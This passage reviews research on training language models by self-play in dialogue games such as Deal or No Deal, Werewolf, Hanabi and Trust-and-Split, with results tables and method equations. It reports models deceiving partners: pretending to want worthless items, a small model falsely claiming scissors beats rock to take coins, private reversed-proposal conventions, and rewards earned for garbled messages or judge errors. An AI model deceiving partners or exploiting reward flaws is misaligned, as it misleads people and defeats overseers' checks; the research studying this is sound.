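Nearly all the deals the trained cooperative model made with a copy of itself were Pareto-optimal, compared with about 59% of its deals with people (38.0 out of 64.0). It also reached fewer deals with people and wasted more points in the deals it did reach. A Pareto-optimal deal can still earn less than the maximum in the cooperative game. For example, giving Ben the book is Pareto-optimal because any change that gave Ana more points would take points from Ben, but that deal earns 16 points instead of 19. This is how the deals between copies could average 13.3 points out of a possible 15 even though almost all of them were Pareto-optimal.

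In the mixed-motive game, two copies of the trained model reached a deal in 96.4% of games, compared with 80.1% for the people recorded by Lewis and colleagues. But only about 48% of the copies' deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 76.9% of the people's.

Much of what GPT-3.5 learned was how to follow the rules. Before training, it made at least one formal error in 56% of cooperative games, such as sending a message and a proposal at the same time or claiming more items than the pool contained. The program returned an explanation of each error and let the model try again, but ended the game after five errors in a row, which happened in 22% of games. In the mixed-motive version, errors occurred in 14% of games and ended 1% of them. After training, errors occurred in fewer than 1% of games in either version.

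Formal errors can't explain most of the early failures, though, because about 93% of games ended without a deal. The two copies usually submitted proposals that didn't add up to the pool. The untrained model also invented items and changed its own values partway through a conversation. Avoiding such mistakes is a more basic skill than working out what a partner wants. It helps with any partner, which may be why so much of the gain carried over to people.

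### How the conversations changed

Over the ten rounds, conversations grew longer in the cooperative game and shorter in the mixed-motive game. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative players gain by sharing everything they know, and report that the models often stated their exact values. In the mixed-motive game, models that argued for too long tended to lose track of the conversation and end without a deal, so the filter removed many of those conversations.

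The longer messages caused no trouble when the model played with a copy of itself, but people sometimes didn't read them to the end and then submitted the wrong proposal. This may partly explain why the trained model reached fewer deals with people in the cooperative game than in the mixed-motive game, even though cooperative players have no reason to hold out for a better share.

Liao's team measured vocabulary by counting the distinct tokens in each round's 500 games. The count fell in the mixed-motive game, but it held steady and even grew in the cooperative game. Longer conversations usually contain more distinct words, so the growth may not mean that the language became more varied. The team also measured the entropy of short word sequences, which falls as text becomes more repetitive. Entropy fell in the mixed-motive game and stayed roughly constant in the cooperative one, so the cooperative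 model does not seem to have narrowed its language to a few stock phrases.

The team also used GPT-4 to check whether the model's writing was consistent with the game. For each round, GPT-4 read 500 games from both players' sides and marked any message that misstated the player's own values, any proposal that was impossible given the pool, and any proposal that contradicted what the players had agreed. These inconsistencies became less common over training. The measure counts both honest mistakes and deliberate lies, which can benefit a player in the mixed-motive game. For example, some of the agents Lewis's team trained on the game in 2017 pretended to want a worthless item so they could give it up later.

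These measures don't show whether people understood what the model wrote. Its scores with human partners are better evidence, because it could not have averaged 11.6 points with them if its words had lost their ordinary meanings.

### The private convention in the zero-sum game

Self-play worked much worse under the zero-sum reward. The average self-play score is always zero in this version, so Liao and colleagues tracked the agreement rate instead. Copies of the model reached more deals with each other over successive rounds, but when each round's model played 100 games against GPT-4, it showed no significant improvement. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time, and the team did not run a full human study.

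The model had learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own, contrary to the prompt. When two copies both did this, their proposals could still add up to the full set of items.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ana will take the book and both hats, and Ben will take the three balls. If they follow the rules, Ana asks for the book and hats and Ben asks for the balls. If both reverse their proposals, Ana asks for the balls and Ben asks for the book and hats. The program accepts this as a valid deal and gives each of them the wrong items. If only Ana reverses her proposal, both players ask for only the balls, so there is no deal. This happens when a trained model plays with a person who follows the rules.

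The filter could do little to remove this habit. Few zero-sum games had a positive score for either player, so the team also kept records with a score of zero if they ended in a valid deal. In the example, the reversed deal gives Ana nothing and Ben 1 point, for zero-sum rewards of −1 and +1, so the filter would keep Ben's record. In the cooperative game, the same mistake would earn both players 1 point instead of 19. That score might pass the filter in the first round, when the average is below one, but not in later rounds, when the average is much higher. This is probably one reason the cooperative reward did not lead to the same convention. Liao and colleagues themselves attribute the convention to the small number of valid deals, since a strange strategy can spread when there are few successes to choose from.

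The result is consistent with the guarantees for zero-sum games, which depend on training that approaches an equilibrium, because a few rounds of imitating its own successes may not bring a model close to one. Failing to reach a deal isn't necessarily bad play in this version either, since two perfect players would also average zero. The model's deals with its copy are a clearer sign of failure, because they relied on a code that other partners didn't know. The numbers in its proposals looked normal but had come to mean the opposite of what the rules said.

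### Self-play compared with task-specific data

In the comparison runs, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example games before applying self-play. For the mixed-motive game, they used the 300 human games taken from Lewis's collection. For the cooperative game, they used a similar number of games that GPT-4 played with itself. They also used GPT-4 examples for the mixed-motive game for comparison. In all three cases, they kept only games with nonzero scores. Each cell gives the average score with a copy of the model, followed by the average score with people.

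| Stage | Cooperative, GPT-4 examples | Mixed-motive, GPT-4 examples | Mixed-motive, human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating the examples | 11.3 / 11.0 | 5.5 / 4.2 | 5.3 / 4.8 |
| After 1 round of self-play | 11.0 / 11.7 | 5.5 / 4.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 |
| After 2 rounds | 11.4 / 11.7 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 5.7 |
| After 3 rounds | 10.8 / 10.5 | 5.6 / 3.6 | 6.1 / 5.5 |

In the mixed-motive game, the model that imitated human games scored 4.8 with people, and the model that used only self-play scored 4.9. Self-play could therefore replace 300 human games, although it took thousands of simulated games. Combining imitation and self-play worked better than either alone, scoring 5.7 after two rounds.

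In the cooperative game, imitating GPT-4 gave a score of 11.0 with people, compared with 11.6 for self-play alone and 11.7 for the two combined. These differences are small given how few games were averaged. They also don't show how self-play compares with human data, because the cooperative training examples all came from GPT-4, not from games between people trying to maximize a shared score.

GPT-4 averaged only 8.8 when playing with a copy of itself, but GPT-3.5 averaged 11.3 after being trained to imitate GPT-4's games. This is probably because the team removed GPT-4's failed games, so GPT-3.5 learned only from the successful ones. Liao and colleagues point out that this amounts to one round of filtered behaviour cloning on another model's games. Much of the benefit may therefore come from imitating successful games, regardless of which model played them.

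By the third round of the mixed-motive run that began with GPT-4 examples, the model's score with a copy of itself had fallen from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people had fallen from 5.8 to 3.6. Some of the drop with people may be chance, but a developer who watched only the self-play score would again have seen little sign of a problem.

### Would a current model gain as much?

Liao and colleagues presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and its initial score of 0.7 left room for a 17-fold improvement. GPT-4 started at 8.8 in the cooperative game, where the highest possible average is 15, so self-play could have multiplied its score by at most 1.7. A model that already reaches a deal in nearly every game can gain only by making better deals, and those accounted for just a quarter of GPT-3.5's cooperative gain.

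No one appears to have published a replication of the cooperative result on a current model. Several newer studies, including *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) and *IB-RL* (2026), train models on Deal or No Deal but reward each player only for its own points. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It tests a variant that rewards each player for the sum of both players' points, but it uses simpler games about dividing items.

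Newer models may also start with different weaknesses. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the untrained small model's main problem in Deal or No Deal was that it often conceded too much after the other player resisted its first offer. Such concessions lower its score in the mixed-motive game, but in the cooperative game they do no harm if the item is worth more to the other player. Training a model to hold firm could therefore even make it a worse partner in the cooperative game.

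Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, on both the cooperative and the mixed-motive version without further training. Each model played 20 games per version with a copy of itself and got no second chance after a format error. The study also included two other dialogue games. Letting GPT-5 write a chain of thought raised the cost by nearly 400% and improved its performance by 31.4%, though the performance figure isn't specific to Deal or No Deal. A replication with a current model would therefore need to compare self-play with giving the untrained model more time to reason.

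## Do later systems and other tasks show the same gains?

Since 2025, several groups have trained newer language models by self-play on other games and conversations, and most of them report gains. But some groups first trained their models on thousands of example games, and some used another language model to score the results instead of the rules of a game. Those gains are weaker evidence of what self-play can do without human data.

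### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, came closest to open conversation. In their method, OMAR, a single model plays everyone in a group. At each turn, it writes each participant's next message separately, based on the conversation so far and that participant's role. The messages are added to the shared history together, so participants can't reply to messages from the same turn. Each participant gets one reward, at the end.

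Training then requires estimating which messages led to that reward. Filtered behaviour cloning, which Liao's team used, doesn't do this. OMAR uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that gives each choice an advantage, a measure of how much better the results after it were than a second network had predicted. PPO normally calculates advantages token by token through the entire text, so the estimates become very noisy in a long conversation.

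OMAR splits the calculation in two. It first treats each turn as a single step. Let V_k be the reward that the second network predicts at the last token of turn k, and let r_k be the reward received at that turn, which is zero until the final one. Then

δ_k = r_k + γV_{k+1} − V_k

measures how much the outlook improved between one turn and the next, and the advantage of turn k is

A_k = δ_k + γλδ_{k+1} + (γλ)²δ_{k+2} + …

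where γ and λ are constants no greater than 1 that reduce the influence of distant turns. A_k then serves as a reward at the end of turn k, and the same calculation runs again over the tokens inside that turn. In a conversation with five turns of 60 tokens each, the outcome travels back across five steps and then 60, instead of 300 in a row.

Jiang's team could not use the usual form of GRPO, a popular alternative that needs no second network. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average. The participants in a conversation aren't separate attempts, because what one gains may depend on what another gives up.

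### Role-play in SOTOPIA

SOTOPIA is a collection of role-play scenarios for two characters, each with a background, a goal and a secret. In one, Sophia needs to sell her apples at $2.00 a pound and Mia wants to pay $1.50. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,200 such scenarios, with up to five turns per character. GPT-5 scored both characters in each finished conversation on seven criteria, including whether they reached their goals, seemed believable and kept up the relationship, and the combined score was the reward.

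The trained model held 100 conversations with the original Qwen-2.5-7B. The team compared it with a model trained by SOTOPIA-RL, an earlier method in which a reward model scores individual utterances. GPT-5-Chat judged the results and gave OMAR moderately higher scores than either the original model or SOTOPIA-RL. The comparison leaves out two of the seven criteria, secrets and financial benefit, on which every model scored close to zero. OMAR's lead was larger on five new measures, such as empathy and willingness to compromise, that the reward had not included. In the apple scenario, for instance, the trained model offered a price of $1.80 for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery.

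Jiang and colleagues conclude that collaborative behaviour can emerge even when the characters have competing goals. However, GPT-5, the judge, gave points for a good relationship and partial credit for a partly achieved goal, so a compromise could raise both characters' scores. That makes SOTOPIA a mixed-motive game in which the judge rewarded compromise fairly directly. The test also scored how well the trained model behaved, so it doesn't establish that the two characters were better off jointly.

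### Werewolf

The second experiment used Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know each other, and the villagers must identify them and vote them out. The werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. The reward comes from the rules of the game. Each player on the winning side gets 1 and the others get 0, and the reward is reduced by a quarter for players voted out early. Teammates cooperate, but the game between the two teams is zero-sum.

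Qwen-3-4B played every role during training. Afterwards, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The villagers' win rate must have fallen from about 45% to 28%, so the result shows an overall improvement only if a different model played the villagers. Jiang's team say they used the same evaluation as for SOTOPIA, where the opponent was the original model, but they don't say which model played which role in this comparison.

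Werewolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% of those eliminated earlier. They had also supported each other more often (41% compared with 32%). The trained model played both groups, so these figures suggest that the behaviours help werewolves survive, but not that self-play taught them. Surviving longer also gives a werewolf more chances to do both, which could explain some of the difference.

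### Was there really no human supervision?

Jiang and colleagues began both their Werewolf and SOTOPIA runs with supervised fine-tuning, although they write that social intelligence "can emerge without human supervision". The Werewolf examples included games played by human experts, so that run belongs in the row for task demonstrations and relied on human data much more than the main runs of Liao and colleagues. In the SOTOPIA run, practice conversations opened with up to two rounds from a dataset that Jiang's team describe as human-prepared.

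The supervised start also makes it hard to say how much self-play added. The SOTOPIA results compare the original model with the fully trained one, but include no score for a model trained only by imitation. That score could matter a lot, because imitation alone produced most of GPT-3.5's improvement in Deal or No Deal.

A separate problem is that one version of GPT-5 produced the SOTOPIA rewards and another judged the test. If both versions give high scores to long, polite, emotionally attentive answers, training will produce such answers and test scores will rise, even if people find the answers tiresome. The five new measures have the same problem because the same judge applied them. Human ratings would help, or at least a judge from an unrelated family of models.

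### What went wrong without the safeguards

When the only reward comes at the end, bad messages get credit if the conversation happens to turn out well. Werewolf makes this worse because one side always wins, however badly everybody plays. The small Qwen models often repeated the game's instructions, copied other players or mixed several languages in one message, and such messages still earned a full reward when their side won.

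Jiang's team added three safeguards. The first was the supervised start, which trained the model on what a normal game looks like. The second was a filter, in which GPT-5 checked whether each message sounded natural, contained at least some reasoning, followed the format and avoided common faults such as repetition. A message that failed received a turn-level reward of zero, whatever happened later in the game. The third was to stop training once too many messages failed the filter or the model's choices became steadily more random. The team reports that without these measures, training failed easily and produced little of value.

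The filter affects readability as well as the score. OMAR's published examples are in clear English, but GPT-5 had been withholding credit from messages that weren't, so the examples can't show that self-play leaves a model's language unchanged. If anything, the failures suggest that self-play does change the language of small models trained with sparse rewards.

### Hanabi and the transfer from competitive games

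*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to training without task-specific human data. It trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a three-card form of poker) and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game. It used no example games, and the main reward came from the games' rules. In Mini Hanabi, both players earned 1 point for each card played correctly, up to 4. The model also got a small bonus for each valid move, while an invalid move ended the game and lost it 10 points. A further penalty discouraged long answers.

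They used a simpler solution to the credit problem than OMAR's. For each turn, they added up the rewards from then to the end of the game, then subtracted the average total for that player's role. That way, a disadvantage from going second, for example, doesn't count as bad play.

Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained the same way, improved from 27.0 to 55.3 in Mini Hanabi and from 4.6 to 37.3 in Simple Hanabi, a harder version it had never practised. On this scale, 100 is perfect play and 0 is the worst performance the team observed. The gains are large, but the model remained far from perfect even in a tiny game. These are also self-play scores, and in full Hanabi such scores were almost no help in predicting how well SAD agents would play with each other.

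The smaller model's Hanabi scores after different kinds of training, given in the table, show where some of the improvement may have come from. The last row uses the rule for assigning credit from *SPIRAL* (2025), which trained language models by self-play only on zero-sum games.

| Training games for Qwen3-4B | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 33.9 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 50.5 | 29.8 |
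| Kuhn Poker | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| All three | 54.3 | 36.8 |
| All three, with SPIRAL's credit rule | 24.9 | 5.5 |

A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe did nearly as well in Mini Hanabi as one trained on Mini Hanabi itself. Since Tic-Tac-Toe can't teach a model what hints mean, the model probably learned general habits, such as making valid moves and keeping track of the position. GPT-3.5's gains in Deal or No Deal similarly came mostly from learning to complete the game.

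The fourth row is puzzling because each of the two games did well on its own. Yuan's team take it as evidence that competitive games don't teach cooperation, but they don't explain the difference, which may be chance variation between training runs.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in AutoGen, a framework in which language models work on problems together, using seven sets of maths and general knowledge questions. The average rose from 79.1% for the original model to 82.2% for the one trained on all three games, while SPIRAL's model reached 80.1%. They credit the cooperative training, but the model trained on poker, a competitive game, had the same average as the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, at 81.5%. The largest gain, 10 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. These results show some transfer, but little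 sign that it comes from learning to cooperate in particular.

Self-play did have one clear advantage over training against a fixed expert. A model that learned Kuhn Poker against a perfect opponent became good at that game but scored zero in all the others, including both versions of Hanabi. The model trained by self-play kept its ability in the other games. Playing against an opponent that changes may stop a model from narrowing its behaviour to whatever beats one particular player.

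### A cooperative game that depends on inference

In the game Cooperative RSA, players describe objects in sentences, whereas hints in Hanabi come from a fixed list. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) built the game around the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) theory, which treats people as choosing the most informative thing to say. A speaker and a listener see the same list of objects, and the speaker has to identify one to the listener by naming one feature per turn. The listener replies with the objects that still seem possible.

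In one example, three of eight objects are circles, all of them blue. One is dry and smooth, another is wet and smooth, and the third is dry and rough. When the speaker says "circle", a literal listener keeps all three. A listener who expects a rational speaker drops the rough one, because "rough" would have been a better clue to it. This saves a turn if the speaker reasons that way, but if the speaker picked a feature at random, the listener may drop the right object and lose the game.

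The reward depends on the number of turns, T. Suppose rational players would need m turns and the target has n relevant features. Above the minimum, the reward is approximately

((n − T) / (n − m))².

With n = 4 and m = 2, the players score 1 if they finish in two turns and 0.25 if they finish in three. No judge is necessary, even though they talk in ordinary language.

Before self-play, Wang's team taught the model this strategy by fine-tuning it on 15,000 dialogues. A program worked out the best feature or set of objects at each turn, and GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 put the moves into conversational English. No person had played the game, but the model started self-play having already seen many nearly ideal games.

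Ordinary PPO updates each player as though the other will stay the same. A new method, foresight optimization, adds a term for how one player's change will affect the other's next update, and how that update will then affect the first player. It takes about three times as long as PPO. In Cooperative RSA, pairs that included a model trained this way earned higher rewards, and the effect was slightly larger when that model was the listener.

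Wang and colleagues also tested the models on seven game-theory tasks from γ-Bench, where each player tries to maximize its own score. Unlike Jiang's team, they scored the model after each stage. The table gives averages for models trained on Cooperative RSA.

| Stage | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| After imitating the dialogues | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| After PPO self-play | 56.2 | 60.7 |
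| After foresight optimization | 59.3 | 62.0 |

The first row is the average of the seven task scores. Wang's team reports an untrained average of 51.49 for Qwen3-14B, which doesn't match those scores and would more than double the model's apparent improvement. With the standard method, imitation improved Llama's average, but the PPO self-play that followed added nothing. For Qwen, self-play added more than imitation did. Neither result measures cooperation, because the seven tasks reward players for pursuing their own interests.

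GRPO failed completely on the cooperative game, with the models collapsing until they produced the same token at every position with a probability of 1. The same method worked in Competitive Taboo, a word game with a winner and a loser. Wang's team suggest that the graded reward caused the collapse. A pair that finds the object in three turns has succeeded, but if the other attempts took two, its score is below average and GRPO penalizes the whole conversation. Their version also compared only four attempts at a time, which makes the average unreliable. Yuan's team also subtracted an average and had no such collapse in Hanabi, but they used batches of 128 game records and gave credit turn by turn. A shared reward therefore doesn't guarantee stable training, and whether training works at all can depend on the details of the method.

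### Is self-play needed to learn the rules?

If much of the benefit comes from learning to complete a game, imitation might provide it using fewer resources. Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, tested this on 16 dialogue games. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 20,202 records of successful games, then on the individual turns from those records, and finally on a mixture that included a few examples that a larger model had either checked or deliberately corrupted for the small model to correct. This is not self-play, because the model never learns from its own games.

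Their score multiplies the percentage of games the model completes without breaking the rules by the quality of its play in them.

| Stage | Games completed | Quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.6% | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| Whole successful games | 85.6% | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| Individual turns | 83.8% | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| With the larger model's help | 83.3% | 68.6 | 57.1 |

Completing more games would by itself have raised the overall score from 11.9 to about 35, half of the total gain. That share was even higher for GPT-3.5 in cooperative Deal or No Deal. Nearly everything the 2B model learned about following the rules came from imitating whole games in a single pass through the data.

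However, the skill transferred little to other domains. In the organisers' final tests, the model gained 32.9 points on unseen material from the same domain but only 6.5 outside it. So imitating records of successful games is an easy way to learn a known game, but self-play may be more useful where no such records exist.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies communication in *Among Us*, a game that combines talk with hidden information. Crewmates try to finish tasks around a map while a few impostors, known only to each other, try to kill them. Each player sees only part of the map, so the crewmates have to pool what they have seen to find the impostors. A claim that someone was near a body can be checked against the map, unlike statements in Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, where players have nothing to check them against.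 This connects words to the game world in a way that a training reward can use. The game still isn't fully cooperative, because some players are lying.

### What self-play does when interests conflict

In the cooperative games discussed so far, a player never gains by not cooperating. Piche and colleagues studied social dilemmas, where each player does better by being selfish but both end up worse off if both are selfish. Their models trained without example games, and the rules determined every reward.

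In Trust-and-Split, the most language-dependent of their three games, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, a private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a coin is worth 10 points or 1 to a player. The players exchange one message each and then claim some number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims.

If both always claim all ten, each receives five, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other. The hands change from round to round, so each averages 27.5 points. If instead the player with the lower value claims nothing, the other gets 100 points, and over many rounds each averages 50. This requires both players to report their hands honestly and trust each other to claim nothing when their own value is lower.

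Piche's team first used ordinary self-play, rewarding each copy for its own points. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses between cooperating and betraying the other, every model cooperated some of the time at first and stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, the models kept telling each other the truth about their hands, but each claimed every coin regardless of what the other said.

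Rewarding both copies for the sum of their points, as in cooperative Deal or No Deal, solved the problem when copies played each other. They averaged 49.9 points, almost the maximum, which supports the cooperative result from Liao's team. But these models also gave away their coins to greedy partners.

The team's own approach adapts an earlier algorithm, Advantage Alignment. In ordinary training, player 1's choice at round t is reinforced according to its advantage, A¹_t. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

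A¹_t + βγA²_t(γA¹_{t−1} + γ²A¹_{t−2} + …)

where A² is the other player's advantage, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the effect. If player 1 has been doing well lately, the bracket is positive, and training favours choices that also help player 2. If player 1 has been doing badly, the bracket is negative, and training favours choices that hurt player 2. The result resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of returning kindness for kindness and punishing betrayal.

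| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward with shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up about eight points when paired with a copy of itself in return for protection from greedy partners. It also takes some advantage of generous partners, so "cooperative" only partly describes it.

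Without the added term, the model became greedy in every run, even though it still practised against earlier versions of itself. Practising against earlier versions helped when combined with the term, particularly in a similar game without messages, where removing those opponents lowered the average score from 111.4 to 82.7.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. When Piche's team tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The team didn't adjust the settings for the new model, so this may be fixable, but so far the positive results come from only one family of models.

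In another experiment, the team trained a selfish Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a cooperative one, a fixed copy of OpenAI's far larger GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 steps, the small model had begun to exploit the large one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A model trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead, because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

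### Where the reward comes from

The examples the model had seen before self-play and the source of its reward are the main limits on what these studies can show.

| Study and task | Examples before self-play | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, SOTOPIA | Conversations from the dataset | GPT-5's scores |
| Jiang and colleagues, Werewolf | Human experts' games | Win or loss, with a GPT-5 filter |
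| Yuan and colleagues, Mini Hanabi | None | Cards played, plus format and length |
| Wang and colleagues, Cooperative RSA | Dialogues from a program and two language models | Number of turns |
| Piche and colleagues, Trust-and-Split | None | Value of the coins |

The two studies with no examples both used simple games with exact scores, while the study with the most natural conversation needed both examples and a judge. The difference comes from the tasks. An untrained model will sometimes succeed by luck in a game with few legal moves, and it can learn from those successes. Success is much harder to define in an open conversation, where a model can also go wrong in many more ways.

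A reward keeps messages meaningful only to the extent that players need to understand them to score. An exact score prevents arguments about who won, but it doesn't ensure that messages make sense. Werewolf had a clear result, yet the models still earned rewards for garbled messages because the result didn't depend on what those messages said.

Jiang's team used a judge as a filter because it can look at the messages directly. But a judge makes errors of its own, and self-play will find them faster than a person would because it tries thousands of conversations and repeats whatever scores well. This risk is greatest when the judge's score is the entire reward, as in SOTOPIA.

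Huq and Madhyastha gave their judge a much smaller role. It could raise or lower the weight of an example by up to a quarter, or drop it altogether, but the correct answer always came from a successful game. The judged examples and corrections made up less than 4% of the final training mixture, but including them raised the overall score from 54.7 to 57.1. With its role restricted this way, a judge with a systematic bias could do only limited damage. The same idea could work in self-play, with the outcome of the game providing most of the reward and the judge rejecting messages that no person would write.

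In many practical conversations, a program can score some parts exactly, but only a judge can assess the rest. For example, a program can check whether Sophia and Mia agreed on a price and how far that price was from what each wanted, but not whether they would want to do business again.

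## Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar partners?

Most of the self-play gains reported since 2025 come from tests that paired the model with a copy of itself or with the version it started from. For Hanabi agents that learned from scratch, such scores were almost useless for predicting how well an agent would play with other partners. A language model may do better with unfamiliar partners because, before self-play begins, it has already trained on many examples of people hinting, bargaining and taking turns. For example, two models could both treat "I don't mind" as "you choose" without having learned that convention from each other.

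### A pretrained model as a population of partners

A stronger version of this idea, and one possible reason why GPT-3.5's gains in cooperative Deal or No Deal carried over to people, is that a pretrained model behaves like a population of partners. Its policy would then be a mixture,

π(m | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) πₖ(m | h),

where h is the conversation so far, m is the next message, πₖ is the way a player of type k would reply, and P(k | h) is the probability of that type given the conversation. A copy of the model would act as a different kind of partner from game to game. Self-play would then offer some of the variety that Fictitious Co-Play gets from training 32 separate agents.

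But self-play can also destroy this variety. Suppose a model follows one convention in 60% of games and a rival convention in the other 40%, and two copies succeed only when they happen to choose the same one. If each round of training imitates the successful games, a convention with share p has a share of

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

in the next round. The 60% becomes 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and after four rounds it is above 99%. By then the population has shrunk to a single type of player.

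That player may still be a good partner. If the convention that started at 60% is also the one most people use, every training run starts out favouring it and will probably settle on it. If the model starts from an even split, chance determines which convention it learns, as it did among the nine equal levers. So a model could do well with strangers because pretraining taught it to favour the conventions they use, even if it doesn't contain a population of partners.

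Both ideas predict that separately trained runs will score about as well with each other as with their own copies, and that scores with people will rise along with self-play scores. A large gap in either case would count against both ideas. The population hypothesis also predicts that giving the copy a range of personalities will make little difference, because the copy should already supply that range. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the score with people began to fall before the tenth round. A shrinking population could have caused this, but so could other changes in the model.

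### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. In most of the study, the same model filled every seat and played ten games at each team size. The simplest of three prompts described the table and what each player knew from hints. The second added strategy advice and a list, computed by the game software, of what each card could still be. The third left out that list, so the model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

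Models that reason at length before acting generally scored above 13 out of 25 with the first two prompts, while other models scored below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 lost about 1.2 points, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7.

When agents kept their own notes, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Ramesh's team put one Grok 3 Mini with one to four o4-minis in the same setting, and the average score was between those two figures. Even when Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns, the team scored about 1.7 points more than o4-minis alone. By contrast, SAD agents from different training runs do far worse together than with their own copies.

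Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from only one pair of models, which they prompted but did not train by self-play. The result therefore describes how well two language models work together before such training, and it can't show whether training would improve or ruin their cross-play.

The models may also have had few conventions that could clash. The level-1 off-belief agent, which uses no conventions, averages almost 21 points in two-player Hanabi. Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored well below that, so they probably lost most of their points by failing to track the cards. A teammate who tracks the cards better helps any team, but conventions would matter more among stronger players, who rely on them for their last few points.

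The same study did train one small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 samples from o3's games, with a language-model judge rating the possible moves. Its Hanabi score with the richer prompt rose from about 4.8 to 12.3. Its win rate also rose from 61% to about 72% in a game where ten players try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. These results again come from copies of the model playing together, and the model learned from o3's games instead of its own. Ramesh's team suggest self-play as a next step.

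### A Hanabi agent that reads text

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained an agent by self-play and then paired it with different partners. The agent, R3D2, reads a written description of the game's state and chooses a legal move, but doesn't converse. It uses TinyBERT, a language model far smaller than those behind chatbots.

Most Hanabi agents receive the state of the game as a string of bits and choose from a fixed list of moves. Adding a player changes the layout of both. R3D2 instead reads the state as text, so another player adds only a few lines. Each move is also a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2". The agent encodes the situation and the move separately, then combines the two encodings to estimate how many points the move will lead to. It can therefore evaluate a move that wasn't available in the games it trained on.

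Sudhakar and colleagues trained three copies from different random seeds and averaged each pairing over 1,000 games. In two-player games, R3D2 agents from different seeds scored about as well with each other as with themselves. Agents that used the same basic learning method but read bit strings did much worse with partners from other seeds. R3D2 also worked better with off-belief agents than the other self-play agents did, and it could join teams of sizes it had not trained in. A version trained with every team size did even better with agents trained by other methods.

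Sudhakar's team offer an explanation based on symmetry. Swapping red and blue changes only a few words of the description, so the agent tends to treat the two situations alike. Other-Play gets a similar effect by relabelling the colours during training. But an agent that read text and chose from a fixed list of moves did worse in cross-play than R3D2, so text wasn't enough by itself.

So ordinary self-play doesn't have to produce private conventions, and whether it does can depend on how the agent receives the game. Language models always receive games as text, so they may get some of this benefit automatically. But the experiment used only three seeds and involved no people. An agent that writes its own messages also has many more ways to develop a private code than one limited to Hanabi's hints.

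### Knowing a convention without using it

Even if pretraining teaches a model how people coordinate, the model may not act on it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together. One prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns.

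Akata's team paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two events for ten rounds. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the pair matched in only half the rounds, even though GPT-4 could recognize the turn-taking. When asked to predict the program's next choice, it was correct from round five onward, or from round three when it saw the same game as an outside observer.

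When a small change to the prompt made GPT-4 predict its partner's choice before making its own, it began to alternate from round five. In a later experiment, 195 people played ten rounds with either the ordinary version or the one that predicted first. Those who played with the second version coordinated more often, earned more points and were more likely to believe that they were playing with a person.

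GPT-4 is several generations old, and the game is mixed-motive, so a newer model might do better in a fully cooperative game. The experiment still weakens the case for predicting how a model will treat a partner from what it has learned about people. It also fits poorly with the idea of a model as a population, because GPT-4 stuck to one strategy instead of taking turns as many people do.

### High scores without shared understanding

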